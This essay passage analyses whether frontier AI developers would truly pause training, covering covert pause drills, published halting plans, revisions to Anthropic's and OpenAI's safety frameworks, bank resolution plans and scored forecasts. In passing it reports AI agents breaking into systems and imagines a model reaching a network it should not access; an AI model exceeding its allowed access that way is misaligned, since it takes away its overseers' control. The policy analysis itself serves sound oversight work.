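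An AI developer could reasonably use scheduled exercises to train its staff and covert ones to find out what they do on a normal day. To learn whether it is willing to pause, it would need its leaders to make a decision that costs the organization money while they believe the danger may be real, and none of these industries' tests includes such a decision.

### Designing a strong drill

Preparation starts with a sealed file in which an outside observer and perhaps two people inside the company record the test alert, the actions the company's own rules require in response, and the conditions for resuming work. The insiders should not be people who would take part in the decision on whether to pause. They and the observer give a copy to somebody independent before the drill, so that nobody can adjust the standard afterwards. The developer agrees only that a drill will happen sometime in the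 next six months.

The alert should be ambiguous, as real evidence would be. Suppose the log shows that a model in training may have reached a network it should not be able to access. One of the insiders has caused the pattern by giving a harmless program an unusual permission, which engineers would need a day or more to discover. Under OpenAI's rule on alarms that staff cannot rule out within 30 minutes, this alert would call for a pause, but the staff have to reach that conclusion themselves. If they decide that the pattern is probably a logging error and do not pause, the drill has found a failure that a scripted exercise would have missed.

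A clock runs from the alert. It should record each step separately, because a single total would mix slow machinery with slow decisions. Here is an invented example:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | The monitoring system raises the alert |
| 02:14 | The engineer on duty opens it |
| 02:40 | An executive with authority to stop the run answers the phone |
| 05:55 | The executive orders the halt |
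| 06:02 | The run stops |
| 11:30 | The last other job using the model stops |

The run stopped 3 hours and 52 minutes after the alert. The machinery accounted for only seven minutes of that. For 3 hours and 15 minutes, somebody with the authority to halt the run knew about the alert but had not halted it. Participants may have spent some of that time on sensible checks, and they should be able to account for it afterwards. But this interval is the part of the timetable most relevant to willingness. The long wait for the last job is a problem of capacity, since the order had already gone out.

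The drill should take place when a pause would be commercially inconvenient. The developer and the observer can agree in advance on which periods qualify, such as the two weeks before a planned release or the last fifth of a long training run, and the observer can pick a day at random from those periods. The observer should check whether the company has changed its schedule, because a developer that has heard rumors of a drill may move a release or save its model more often than usual.

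It is hard to decide how long the leaders should believe the alert is real. Telling them the truth as soon as they order a halt would limit the drill to testing their first reaction, but if they don't find out for days, they may cancel a launch, alarm investors or report a nonexistent incident to the authorities. A reasonable compromise is to tell them when the company resumes the run, when it refuses to stop it, or after 72 hours, whichever comes first. Whoever holds the sealed file follows events throughout and ends the drill early if a false report is about to leave the company or a real emergency occurs.

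During the halt, the company keeps a log of overrides and exemptions. An override is a decision to continue despite a rule or a recommendation to stop. An exemption allows a particular job to continue. Each entry lists who asked, why, who agreed and how many chips were involved. A developer can halt a run in name while most of the work carries on. It might exempt a dozen experiments that use the same model, or move the idle chips to a sister model that is nearly as capable, so the log should also include what happened to the chips. The Future of Life Institute has already raised concerns about who can overrule whom. It urges OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

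The developer has to set the conditions for resuming before the alert appears. Otherwise, tired managers can decide on the second day that the problem looks small enough. The Future of Life Institute similarly complains that developers' recent statements in favor of a coordinated pause don't specify what would end one or who would judge. In the drill, the conditions might be that engineers have found the cause and shown that removing it stops the alert, and that somebody outside the training team has signed off. Axios reported that when Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, the teams similarly had to meet exit criteria before they could go back.

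Planting a cause that engineers can find makes this part of the drill much harder to fake. The sealed file names the altered permission, so if the company says it has solved the problem and restarts the run without having found that permission, the observer can prove that it resumed on a guess.

The developer then publishes an after-action report with the timetable, a summary of the log, the failures and a date for fixing each one. It can leave out details that would help an attacker, as long as the observer confirms that the omissions do not change the result. Before the drill, the developer has to commit to publishing the report and announce how many drills it will hold. Otherwise, it could hold several in private and publish only the best. For example, an unprepared company with a 30% chance of passing any one drill would have about a 66% chance of passing at least one of three.

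Such reports would allow some comparison between developers. For example, Company A might take nearly four hours to halt, grant two small exemptions and stay stopped until it finds the planted cause. Company B might halt within 20 minutes, exempt jobs that use 40% of the chips and restart the next day without an explanation. Company B would have the better emergency system and rank first on response time, but Company A would have given more evidence that it is willing to pause. The comparison is fair only if both drills came at similarly awkward moments and neither company guessed that it was a drill.

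### Objections

A discussion exercise or an announced halt reveals little about willingness to pause, because staff know that the run will resume and are not deciding whether to give up a lead. The covert design reveals more, because for up to three days the leaders do not know how long the halt will last or whether the danger is real. Even so, under the assumptions used earlier, completing a 72-hour halt raises the chance that a developer would accept a 180-day pause only from 25% to about 30%. The rise would be smaller if the leaders suspected a drill and wanted to look good.

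Bad results from a pause drill are more useful than good ones. A developer that won't stop for three days on evidence its own rules treat as serious is unlikely to stop for six months on similar evidence. Before drawing that conclusion, an observer should rule out other reasons for the refusal, such as the developer correctly guessing that the alert was a test.

Another worry is that, after a few drills, engineers will recognize the style of a test alert and managers will know they are expected to halt. American nuclear regulators address this problem by requiring plants to vary their scenarios enough that participants do not respond out of habit, and to include some accidents with little or no release of radiation. A developer could likewise include alerts that, on proper inspection, do not require a halt. Staff would then have to look at the evidence, and a company would not automatically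 get full marks for stopping everything at the first alarm.

Drills are also meant to give teams practice. OpenAI wanted "muscle memory", and a team that has halted a run five times will be better at it in a real emergency. This practice is only a problem when outsiders compare developers, because a company on its fifth drill should be faster than one on its first. The after-action report should therefore give the number of previous drills.

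Drills can also lead staff to take alerts less seriously. If serious alerts are rare, even two drills a year could make up half of them, and an engineer who receives a real one might assume it is another test. That would be worse than having no drills. The company needs a rule that everyone treats every alert as real until the holder of the sealed file says otherwise, through a channel that an intruder or a misbehaving model could not imitate. It should also discipline anyone who ignores an alert because they assumed it was a drill, even if they were right.

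A few drills might make staff more alert. Most false alarms come from the monitoring system itself rather than from drills, and people who never see a genuine problem tend to stop looking carefully. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Searching pictures is very different from running a training cluster, but the result gives some reason to think that occasional alerts that deserve a full response will keep people attentive to the rest. The company can also reduce fatigue by telling staff afterwards what the drill found and what it will change.

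The last objection is cost. Suppose a run uses 50,000 chips that rent for $3 an hour. A 72-hour halt wastes $10.8 million in rent, before counting the effect of a later release or the risk that the run does not restart properly. That is a lot to spend on weak evidence, since the halt would cost willing and unwilling developers the same amount. Their behavior while they are losing the money might distinguish them, including how many exemptions they grant and whether they wait until the cause is found before restarting.

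A developer can limit disruption by using the less disruptive drills for whatever they can measure. Discussion exercises are enough to show who has authority, and a covert test of the decision chain every few months would measure its speed, though some staff might lose sleep. A live halt might then be necessary only once a year. A three-day halt would take up less than 1% of the year, and developers have accepted longer delays for other reasons. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 lasted two weeks, and Amodei has said that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

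Developers will be tempted to reduce their losses further by halting a small experimental run or holding the drill during planned maintenance. Either would still test the process for halting a run, and the company could truthfully report that it had carried out a live halt. But the drill would avoid the awkward timing and most of the loss, so an observer should give the result about as much weight as a test of the decision chain.

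## What does a published halting plan reveal?

So far, developers have published only fragments of halting plans, mostly inside their safety frameworks. A company may promise to stop if the risk becomes too high but not explain who would give the order, which jobs could continue or how it would pay its suppliers during the pause. Its managers would then have to settle those questions during the emergency, when they would have strong reasons to favor carrying on.

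### What a usable plan settles

A usable plan answers at least the ten questions below. The answers shown are invented. A checkpoint is a copy of a model that engineers save partway through training.

| Question | Answer too vague to check | Answer an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Leadership | The head of security can stop any run alone, and only the board can restart it |
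| What stops? | Development of the model | The training run and every job that uses the model or its checkpoints |
| What is exempt? | Essential research | Safety tests on up to 2% of the company's chips, each with an entry in a log |
| What happens to checkpoints? | The company secures them | Two people from different teams must approve any access |
| What happens to staff? | The company supports them | Training engineers move to security work on full pay, and nobody's bonus depends on a release date |
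| What happens to customers? | The company minimizes disruption | They keep their existing models, and no contract promises a new one by a set date |
| Who pays? | The company plans responsibly | A trustee holds enough money for six months |
| How long can it last? | As long as necessary | There is no limit, but the company publishes a review every 30 days |
| What permits work to resume? | Adequate safeguards | The model passes named tests, and an outside assessor confirms the results |
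| Who can change the plan? | The company reviews it regularly | The board can, with 90 days' notice, but never during a halt |

Stopping should be easier than restarting. If an engineer halts a run by mistake, the company loses a few hours, but a mistaken restart could let a dangerous model do harm. A manager whose bonus depends on a release date will tend to argue for exemptions. A fixed time limit is also risky. If a halt ends after 60 days whether or not anyone has fixed the problem, teams that want to continue can wait until it expires.

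### What developers have published

The comparison below covers versions 1.0 (2023), 2.2 (2025) and 3.4 (2026) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It also covers OpenAI's Preparedness Framework from April 2025 and the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in 2025.

| Framework | What stops | Who decides | What permits work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 | Training, if a test gives a warning before the next level of safeguards is ready | Not stated for a pause | The next safety level is defined and its protections are in place, or the test proves too cautious |
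| Anthropic, 2.2 | Training of any model at least as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | ASL-3 security is in place and sufficient for the model |
| Anthropic, 3.4 | Development and release "as needed", in two situations that depend on rivals | The same two people, and sometimes the board and an outside trust | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, safety measures that match rivals', or the loss of a significant lead |
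| OpenAI, 2025 | Release at the High level, and development at the Critical level | Company leaders, with advice from staff and oversight by a board committee | Safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | External release, and large-scale internal use of models that greatly speed up AI research | Internal review bodies | Reviewers accept a written case that the model is safe enough |
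| Meta, 2025 | Release at high risk, and development at critical risk | Senior leaders | Safeguards that lower the risk |
| xAI, 2025 | A system in use, if running it would make a catastrophe materially more likely | The company | A more targeted response is ready |

These promises differ more than they seem to. xAI's rule covers shutting down a system that people are already using, but not stopping training. Under Meta's framework, a model reaches critical risk only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and Meta cannot reduce the danger. If a rival had already released a model with the same ability, Meta could argue that its own was no longer unique.

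OpenAI has the plainest rule about development. If a model in training reaches the Critical level, OpenAI will "require safeguards to sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development", whether or not it plans to release the model. Under its guidelines for particular risks, it will also halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. Taken literally, that halt could end once OpenAI had specified the safeguards, although the general rule would still require safeguards that work.

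OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* filled in some of the missing parts. It proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would reverse the usual burden, because a run would stop unless someone had justified continuing it. However, OpenAI described full safety cases of the kind used in aviation as an aspiration and was still working on the rules.

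OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping research jobs, called Control Room. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), it cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researcher who wrote the program did not include a way to stop it. The output also stops if Control Room fails. These details are easier to test than most published details about halting, but they cover only the first minute of a pause.

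A plan also depends on people who may leave or change jobs. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. An outsider could quickly settle such a question if the plan named the posts it relied on and the company reported each month whether they were filled.

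The largest gap in published halting plans is funding. Anthropic's original policy was the most complete on this point: "We will manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". Anthropic also promised to maintain its business partners' access to existing models during a pause and to check its contracts with distributors against the policy. If a model had already passed the next safety level, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights, and the chief executive and head of security would meet with others to decide whether to delete them.

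Anthropic did not say how much money it would set aside, so outsiders could not have checked the financial promise closely. The promise is absent from versions 2.2 and 3.4, and Anthropic does not mention its removal in the changelog.

### How Anthropic's commitment changed

Under version 1.0, if a test gave a warning and the next set of protections was not ready, Anthropic had to pause training while staff worked out whether the danger was real. Anthropic allowed one exception for competition. In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, it might loosen the rules after consulting governments. In a footnote, Anthropic added that the danger of other companies' language models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous too.

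Williams and Freund point out that the second version, from October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic could now consider lowering its required safeguards if any other frontier developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. This clause was in a footnote, and many readers seem to have missed it or given it little weight.

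Version 2.2 kept the rule that training would pause until ASL-3 security was ready, but also included alternatives. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve interim measures that were faster or simpler and gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the model's weights in an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would replace a deployed model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It said such steps "should rarely be necessary". The pause rule mentioned only the full security standard, so it is unclear whether an interim measure could have ended a pause.

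Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, changed the policy's starting point, according to Williams and Freund. Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not keep up. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not remove the protections it already had.

The remaining commitments to delay are narrower than they may sound. One applies only when Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop a similarly capable model, and it ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. This roughly limits how long the delay can last. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead of a rival that keeps working at the same pace, and considers two months the smallest significant lead. It has then committed to a delay of only about two months,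 even if it hasn't solved the safety problem by then.

The other commitment has no such time limit, but it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at the same level can make a good case for its own safety. If there were four such competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 50% chance of getting that evidence for each, it would have evidence for all four only about 6% of the time. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either commitment applies, and will then have to rely on its judgment.

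In version 3.1, released about five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. It described the changes in that version as mostly clarifications. The wording leaves a pause possible but rules out almost nothing, because a company could briefly consider a pause, reject it and still have kept its word.

A new safeguard applies if Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals already impose similar risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the risk report behind the decision. The published version would have to describe how competitors compare and what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. This would leave a record of why the company continued, but it would not stop the company from continuing.

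### The dispute over the change

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky writes that he and METR promoted responsible scaling policies in 2023 to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He argues that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that METR's original proposal suggested exceptions for cases where rivals rushed ahead. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it could not back out of its commitments.

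Critics replied that this impression had not come from careless reading. One recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding in exactly this way. He argued that if the commitment had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have said so in the policy. Mowshowitz noted that Karnofsky was not working at Anthropic when the company made the commitments. The critics have a strong case about version 1.0, where the exception covered only an extreme emergency, but Karnofsky's case is stronger from October 2024 onward.

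Karnofsky mainly argues that goals work when they are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's old policy pushed many parts of the company to cooperate on making its models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and he believes the company would not have done as well without it. The unreachable goal of protection against state-backed thieves had no such effect, because staff could only gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not take effect soon. The new policy replaces such requirements with a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

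This is a good reason to replace an unreachable security standard, but it does not by itself justify dropping the pause, because Anthropic was supposed to pause if it could not reach the standard in time. Critics saw that "if-then" structure as the policy's central safety feature and had expected Anthropic to adjust the details around it. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically.

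He also defends the timing. He thinks that if Anthropic had waited until a trigger arrived and then used its exception, other companies would have learned that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient, and the public would not have become alarmed. An early, reasoned revision seemed more honest to him. Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion, although their first reaction was negative. They would rather have a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it will not keep. Anyone trying to judge Anthropic's willingness to pause also benefited from learning of the revision in February rather than during an emergency.

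Another critic objected to dividing developers into cautious and reckless ones. He argued that a company that matches a reckless rival's pace to stay in the race is no longer cautious in any useful sense. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave Time magazine the company's opposing view. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that he saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

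Some participants doubted that the written promise had ever mattered much. In their view, a company that pauses will do so because it thinks pausing is wise, for the same reasons that led it to write the policy. Williams and Freund disagree in part, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run in November 2026, when it no longer had a general commitment to pause. This suggests that a company can delay for several weeks without a promise, but gives little indication of whether a promise would help sustain a delay of many months.

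### What a plan can prove

A detailed halting plan reveals more than a general promise to pause because outsiders can check the details, whereas any developer can publish a general promise. If a plan names an officer with authority to stop any run, an inspector can ask that officer whether they know they have this authority and whether their account has the permissions to use it. A false answer would damage the company. Truthful confirmation of both would be good evidence that the company can stop a run, but would reveal little about whether the officer's superiors would leave it stopped.

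The length of pause that a company can afford is easier to calculate than the length it would choose:

months funded = money reserved ÷ (monthly costs − monthly income)

Suppose a developer has reserved $3 billion, spends $1.2 billion a month and earns $700 million a month from its existing models. It can afford to pause for six months. If customers move to newer rivals and income falls by 10% each month after the first, the money lasts a little under five months. A plan that promises to pause for a year "if necessary" would not be credible unless the company could raise more money or cut its costs.

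A cash reserve is weaker evidence of willingness because an unwilling company can hold the same cash in case of a recession, then spend it on more chips when a trigger arrives. During a pause, a company can also use its idle training chips to serve paying customers, especially when computing power is scarce. Planning to do this makes a pause easier to sustain, but it also means that a short pause would demonstrate less sacrifice.

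Contract terms can do more to distinguish the two kinds of developer, because some terms are valuable only to a company that might use them. Suppose a chip supplier charges $150 million for the right to suspend payments during a safety pause, and using that right would save $500 million. A willing developer that sees a 20% chance of pausing would save $100 million on average. If buying the right also brings a reputational benefit worth $100 million, as in the earlier example, the willing developer gains $50 million overall. An unwilling developer gets only the reputational benefit and loses $50 million. At a price below $100 million, both would buy the right, so the purchase would be much weaker evidence of willingness to pause.

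This works only if the terms are narrow, because even a company unwilling to pause would want the right to suspend payments whenever business was slow. An inspector should also look for terms that discourage a pause, such as a penalty for missing a release date or a loan that the company must repay early if it stops training.

Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Such spending happens before a trigger, so outsiders can see whether the company keeps its word without waiting for an emergency. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, which is a substantial and continuing expense. But a company that did not intend to pause for long might accept that expense anyway to avoid another embarrassing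 break-in by its own models.

Exceptions are sometimes the most informative part of a plan. Anthropic says it would stop delaying once its lead was gone, and readers can probably believe this because a developer has little reason to advertise such an exception. The exception also gives readers a rough upper limit on the delay the company is prepared to promise. A competitor that promises to pause unconditionally might be more willing to pause, or might have thought less about the question.

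### Living wills for banks

Banks have more experience planning for an event that their managers hope to avoid. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States required its largest banks to write resolution plans, known as living wills, explaining how they could go through bankruptcy without bringing down the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation review these plans. If both agencies find that a plan is not credible and the bank does not correct it, they can impose stricter financial requirements or restrict the bank's growth, and can eventually order it to sell parts of its business.

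In April 2016, the agencies jointly rejected the plans of five banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The faults included poor estimates of how much cash parts of a bank would need while it was failing, and weak triggers for telling its board when to act. Four of the banks fixed the faults by the October deadline, but Wells Fargo did not. In December, the agencies barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank businesses, and they lifted the restrictions only after it submitted an acceptable revision the following spring.

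These banks had large legal departments and knew that regulators would read their plans, yet five submitted inadequate ones. AI developers' halting plans have had much less scrutiny and probably contain similar faults. The agencies could find the faults because they saw confidential figures, and could get the banks to fix them because they could impose penalties. A member of the public reading a safety framework can't see confidential figures or impose penalties.

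A plan that has passed this stage may still go unused, as happened with Credit Suisse. Swiss authorities had spent years preparing for the bank's possible failure. Under their plan, shareholders and bondholders would have borne the losses while the authorities restructured the bank. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023, the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, got this option ready, but the government instead used emergency powers to arrange a state-supported takeover by UBS, another Swiss bank. Within days, the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said she had concluded that a global bank could not simply be wound up according to the plan.

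The officials who set the plan aside may have been right, since nobody had ever tried it on a bank of that size and investors were already nervous. A developer's leaders could reason the same way at a trigger. They would be comparing a long, untested pause with an attractive alternative, such as extra monitoring or a release to selected customers, and could sincerely believe that the people who wrote the plan had not foreseen the situation. An observer should therefore expect even good plans to fail sometimes without anyone acting in bad faith.

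Some of the advance preparation did have an effect. FINMA wrote off about 16 billion Swiss francs' worth of Credit Suisse bonds, whose terms provided for a write-off in a crisis. Bondholders sued, and in October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the write-off had been unlawful. FINMA said it would appeal. A developer that relies on contract terms to make a pause affordable should expect suppliers and investors to challenge those terms too, and should have them reviewed by someone who would argue the challengers' case.

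The comparison is limited because a developer that reaches a trigger can usually carry on easily and its own executives decide whether to, whereas a failing bank cannot carry on as before and, in the Swiss case, public officials decided what would happen to it. If officials with legal powers and years of preparation preferred another option to their plan, a company with a voluntary plan and a commercial reason to continue is likely to find an alternative to pausing.

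### How a developer could game its plan

Vague wording is the simplest way for a developer to avoid committing itself to a halt. Phrases such as "strong argument", "significant lead" and "sufficiently minimize" have to be interpreted, usually by the developer. In 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a warning level before protections were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold or adopt additional protocols, such as more precise tests. Almost any response would have satisfied that sentence. Evaluators can test for vagueness by giving the developer several hypothetical cases and asking whether its plan requires a halt in each. If two of its senior staff answer separately and disagree, the plan leaves much of the decision to interpretation.

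Some vagueness honestly reflects how hard a threshold is to define. Anthropic has revised its definition of the automated-research threshold twice since the February rewrite and admits that the definition is hard to apply. Under the July 2026 wording, the company would not consider the threshold crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing overall progress by the same amount. This is arguably reasonable, because overall progress would not be accelerating, but it also means that the company could rely heavily on AI researchers without crossing the threshold.

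Exemptions can let much of a developer's work continue without changing the plan's main promise. The pause rule in version 2.2 appeared under a heading about monitoring pretraining. A developer with a similar rule could stop pretraining and continue to improve an existing model through reinforcement learning. If pretraining used 30% of its chips, the other 70% would still be running during what it could truthfully call a training pause. A plan should therefore state the share of all computing that would stop. Interim measures need similar limits, such as an expiry date and confirmation from someone outside the company that they are as protective as the measures they replace.

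The hardest tactic to prevent is amending the plan shortly before it would require a pause. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to publish a new policy before any changes took effect. In version 3.4, it promises to publish "prior to or on" the effective date, so it could announce and apply a change on the same day. The board must approve changes after consulting the trust, which stops the chief executive from acting alone but does not require a delay. Anthropic has already made a late change, narrowing its ASL-3 security requirements in the same month that it put them into effect.

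OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make it harder for the company to weaken its requirements quietly, although it would decide for itself whether it had met them.

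A notice period for amendments is more practical than a ban, because early plans will contain mistakes. If changes that weaken a plan take effect only after 90 days, a developer that reaches a trigger tomorrow has to follow the current version or openly break it. Changes that strengthen the plan could apply immediately. Observers can apply a version of this rule without the developer's agreement, by keeping old copies and judging its conduct against the plan in force 90 days before the trigger. At every amendment, they should also check whether the old plan would have required the developer to pause that day. If so, the developer has failed the test by rewriting the plan.

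## Can forecasts registered in advance show whether a developer would pause?

Anyone can estimate the probability that a developer would pause if a defined trigger were reached. If somebody else records that forecast, the developer can't rewrite it later, as it could its own halting plan. Until the trigger is reached, the forecast's value depends mostly on who made it. A 70% forecast from an outsider summarizes what is already known, while the same forecast from the developer's chief executive gives the public a number to hold against the company later.

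### Wording a forecast

The forecast "The company will probably pause if its models become too dangerous" is compatible with almost anything the company might do, but the invented forecast below could turn out wrong. Its author gives a 70% chance that Developer X will pause on the following terms.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Developer | X and any company it controls |
| Trigger | By December 31, 2027, an outside evaluator reports that one of X's models has crossed the automated-research threshold in X's safety framework, and that the safeguards the framework requires are not in place |
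| What counts as a pause | X stops training that model and every model at least as capable, and uses them only for safety tests on up to 2% of its chips |
| What does not count | A delayed release, a halt that a government orders, or a stoppage due to a fault |
| Minimum length | 60 days in a row, starting within 14 days of the report |
| Deadline | The judges announce the result 90 days after the report |
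| Judge | Three named people with no financial interest in any developer, who can inspect X's computing records |
| If X changes its framework | The version in force on the day of the forecast still applies |
| If the trigger never occurs | The forecast is void, and nobody's score changes |

The trigger depends on an outside evaluator so that X cannot avoid it by staying silent. It also requires the safeguards to be missing. In May 2025, Manifold, a play-money betting site, resolved "yes" on a question about whether any model released by the end of that year would reach Anthropic's ASL-3 level. But Anthropic had switched on the ASL-3 safeguards, so it had no reason under its policy to stop. A forecast triggered by the threshold alone would have counted Anthropic's continuing as a refusal to pause.

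Small differences in wording can decide how a forecast resolves. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, considered whether Anthropic would reach its next safety tier by May 2027. Anthropic had already reported in a filing for its share offering that it had met its policy's threshold for AI research. FutureSearch concluded that this did not settle the question, because the statement was about the company as a whole and named no model.

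A forecast question also needs to specify which delays don't count as a pause. In 2023, traders on Manifold disagreed over whether OpenAI's statements about GPT-4 counted as slowing its research, since they seemed to be about delaying release rather than training. In 2026, Manifold opened a question on whether OpenAI would delay or withdraw a model because of demands from the US government, after export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw one. Delays like that should be excluded because they don't show whether a developer would pause voluntarily.

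A question about a single minimum length also reveals little about how long forecasters expect a pause to last. The same forecaster might give 85% for a pause of at least 14 days, 70% for at least 60 days and 20% for at least 180 days, which would mean they expect X to pause but to resume within six months. Forecasters could answer each question twice, once assuming a rival is a month behind and once assuming X is a year ahead.

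### Scoring it

The usual scoring rule comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a pause counts as 1 and no pause as 0, so lower is better. If X pauses, a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and one of 30% scores 0.49. If X does not pause, the same forecasts score 0.64 and 0.09. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

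The rule rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* but reports *p* expects to score

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who believes 70% expects 0.21 if they say so and 0.25 if they exaggerate to 90%.

However, a chief executive can score well while being unwilling to pause. One who forecasts a 5% chance of pausing and then carries on scores 0.0025, which is almost perfect. Observers should judge willingness by the forecast itself, and use the score to judge how far to trust that person's forecasts.

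Even telling which of two forecasters is better would take more triggers than anyone is likely to see. Suppose developers pause at 70% of triggers, and one forecaster always predicts a 70% chance of a pause while another always predicts 50%. After five triggers, the better forecaster would have only a 53% chance of being ahead and a 31% chance of being tied. It would take more than 80 triggers for the expected lead to be twice its standard deviation.

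### Forecasts about real pauses

People have been forecasting pauses since at least 2023 on Manifold, on the real-money markets Kalshi and Polymarket, and on Metaculus, where forecasters compete for accuracy. The table gives five examples. The Kalshi figure comes from Solflare, which displayed the market, and the Polymarket figure comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

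| Question | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announce a pause in all training above a certain size before 2026? (Metaculus) | 5% in October 2024 | The deadline passed without an announcement |
| Will Anthropic's 2023 security commitments cause it to pause for at least a month? (Manifold) | 21% in February 2025 | Probably no |
| Will a major technology company publicly pause or limit AI development over safety before 2027? (Manifold) | 25% in May 2026 | Ambiguous |
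| Will xAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pause any AI research, training or development for safety reasons before 2027? (Kalshi) | 13% in June 2026 | Probably yes, but depends on the judge |
| Will Anthropic pause AI training by the end of October 2026? (Polymarket) | 40% on October 10, 2026 | October passed without an announcement |

Each of these forecasts is about whether a pause will happen by some date or because of some policy, so it combines the chance of a trigger with the chance that the developer would pause in response. A true conditional forecast would estimate only the second. A forecast of 3% could come from someone who thinks a trigger is 10% likely and a pause would follow 30% of the time, or from someone who thinks a trigger is 60% likely and a pause would follow 5% of the time. The first person thinks the developer is six times as likely to pause once a trigger is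 reached.

The Metaculus question was the easiest to settle. By November 2025, according to Metaculus, its forecasters put the chance of a qualifying pause before the deadline at 0.1%. They were right, but mostly because of the deadline, since OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning the following summer. Even that might not have counted, because the question required a pause in all training runs above a certain size.

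The Manifold question about Anthropic's commitments grew out of an argument on LessWrong in October 2023. The market's creator thought the commitments were a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it wanted, so they would never stop it from training. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, thought there was "a reasonable chance" of a pause, but did not know whether Anthropic would announce an internal one. The two agreed to judge the outcome together and, if they disagreed, to consult five other named people in a set order.

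The creator also said that if Anthropic changed its policy, commitments that were roughly stronger in every respect could still lead to a yes, but a mixture of other changes would mean no. Under that rule, Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite means no. Its delay to pretraining later that year lasted longer than a month, but the 2023 commitments did not cause it. One participant on Manifold had objected that Anthropic might pause for a month or two, make a token effort and resume, and put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problems at about 5%.

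Another LessWrong user made a similar prediction in a comment written after the Seoul commitments of May 2024. The user did not expect Anthropic to pause for as long as it took to make its safeguards sufficient, at least if powerful AI arrived as soon as Dario Amodei expected. The user thought such a long pause would be imprudent given what other developers were doing. Anthropic's removal of its general commitment to pause fits the prediction well. The six-week delay does not refute it, because nobody has shown that Anthropic's safeguards will be sufficient when training begins. However, the prediction cannot be scored, because it did not include a probability, a deadline or a standard for sufficient safeguards.

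Karnofsky's February 2026 statement has the same weakness. He said that no frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. Six months later, OpenAI slowed work on Astra under its own framework. Whether he was wrong depends on what "significantly" means and how much of the slowdown was due to the framework rather than to break-ins by OpenAI's agents.

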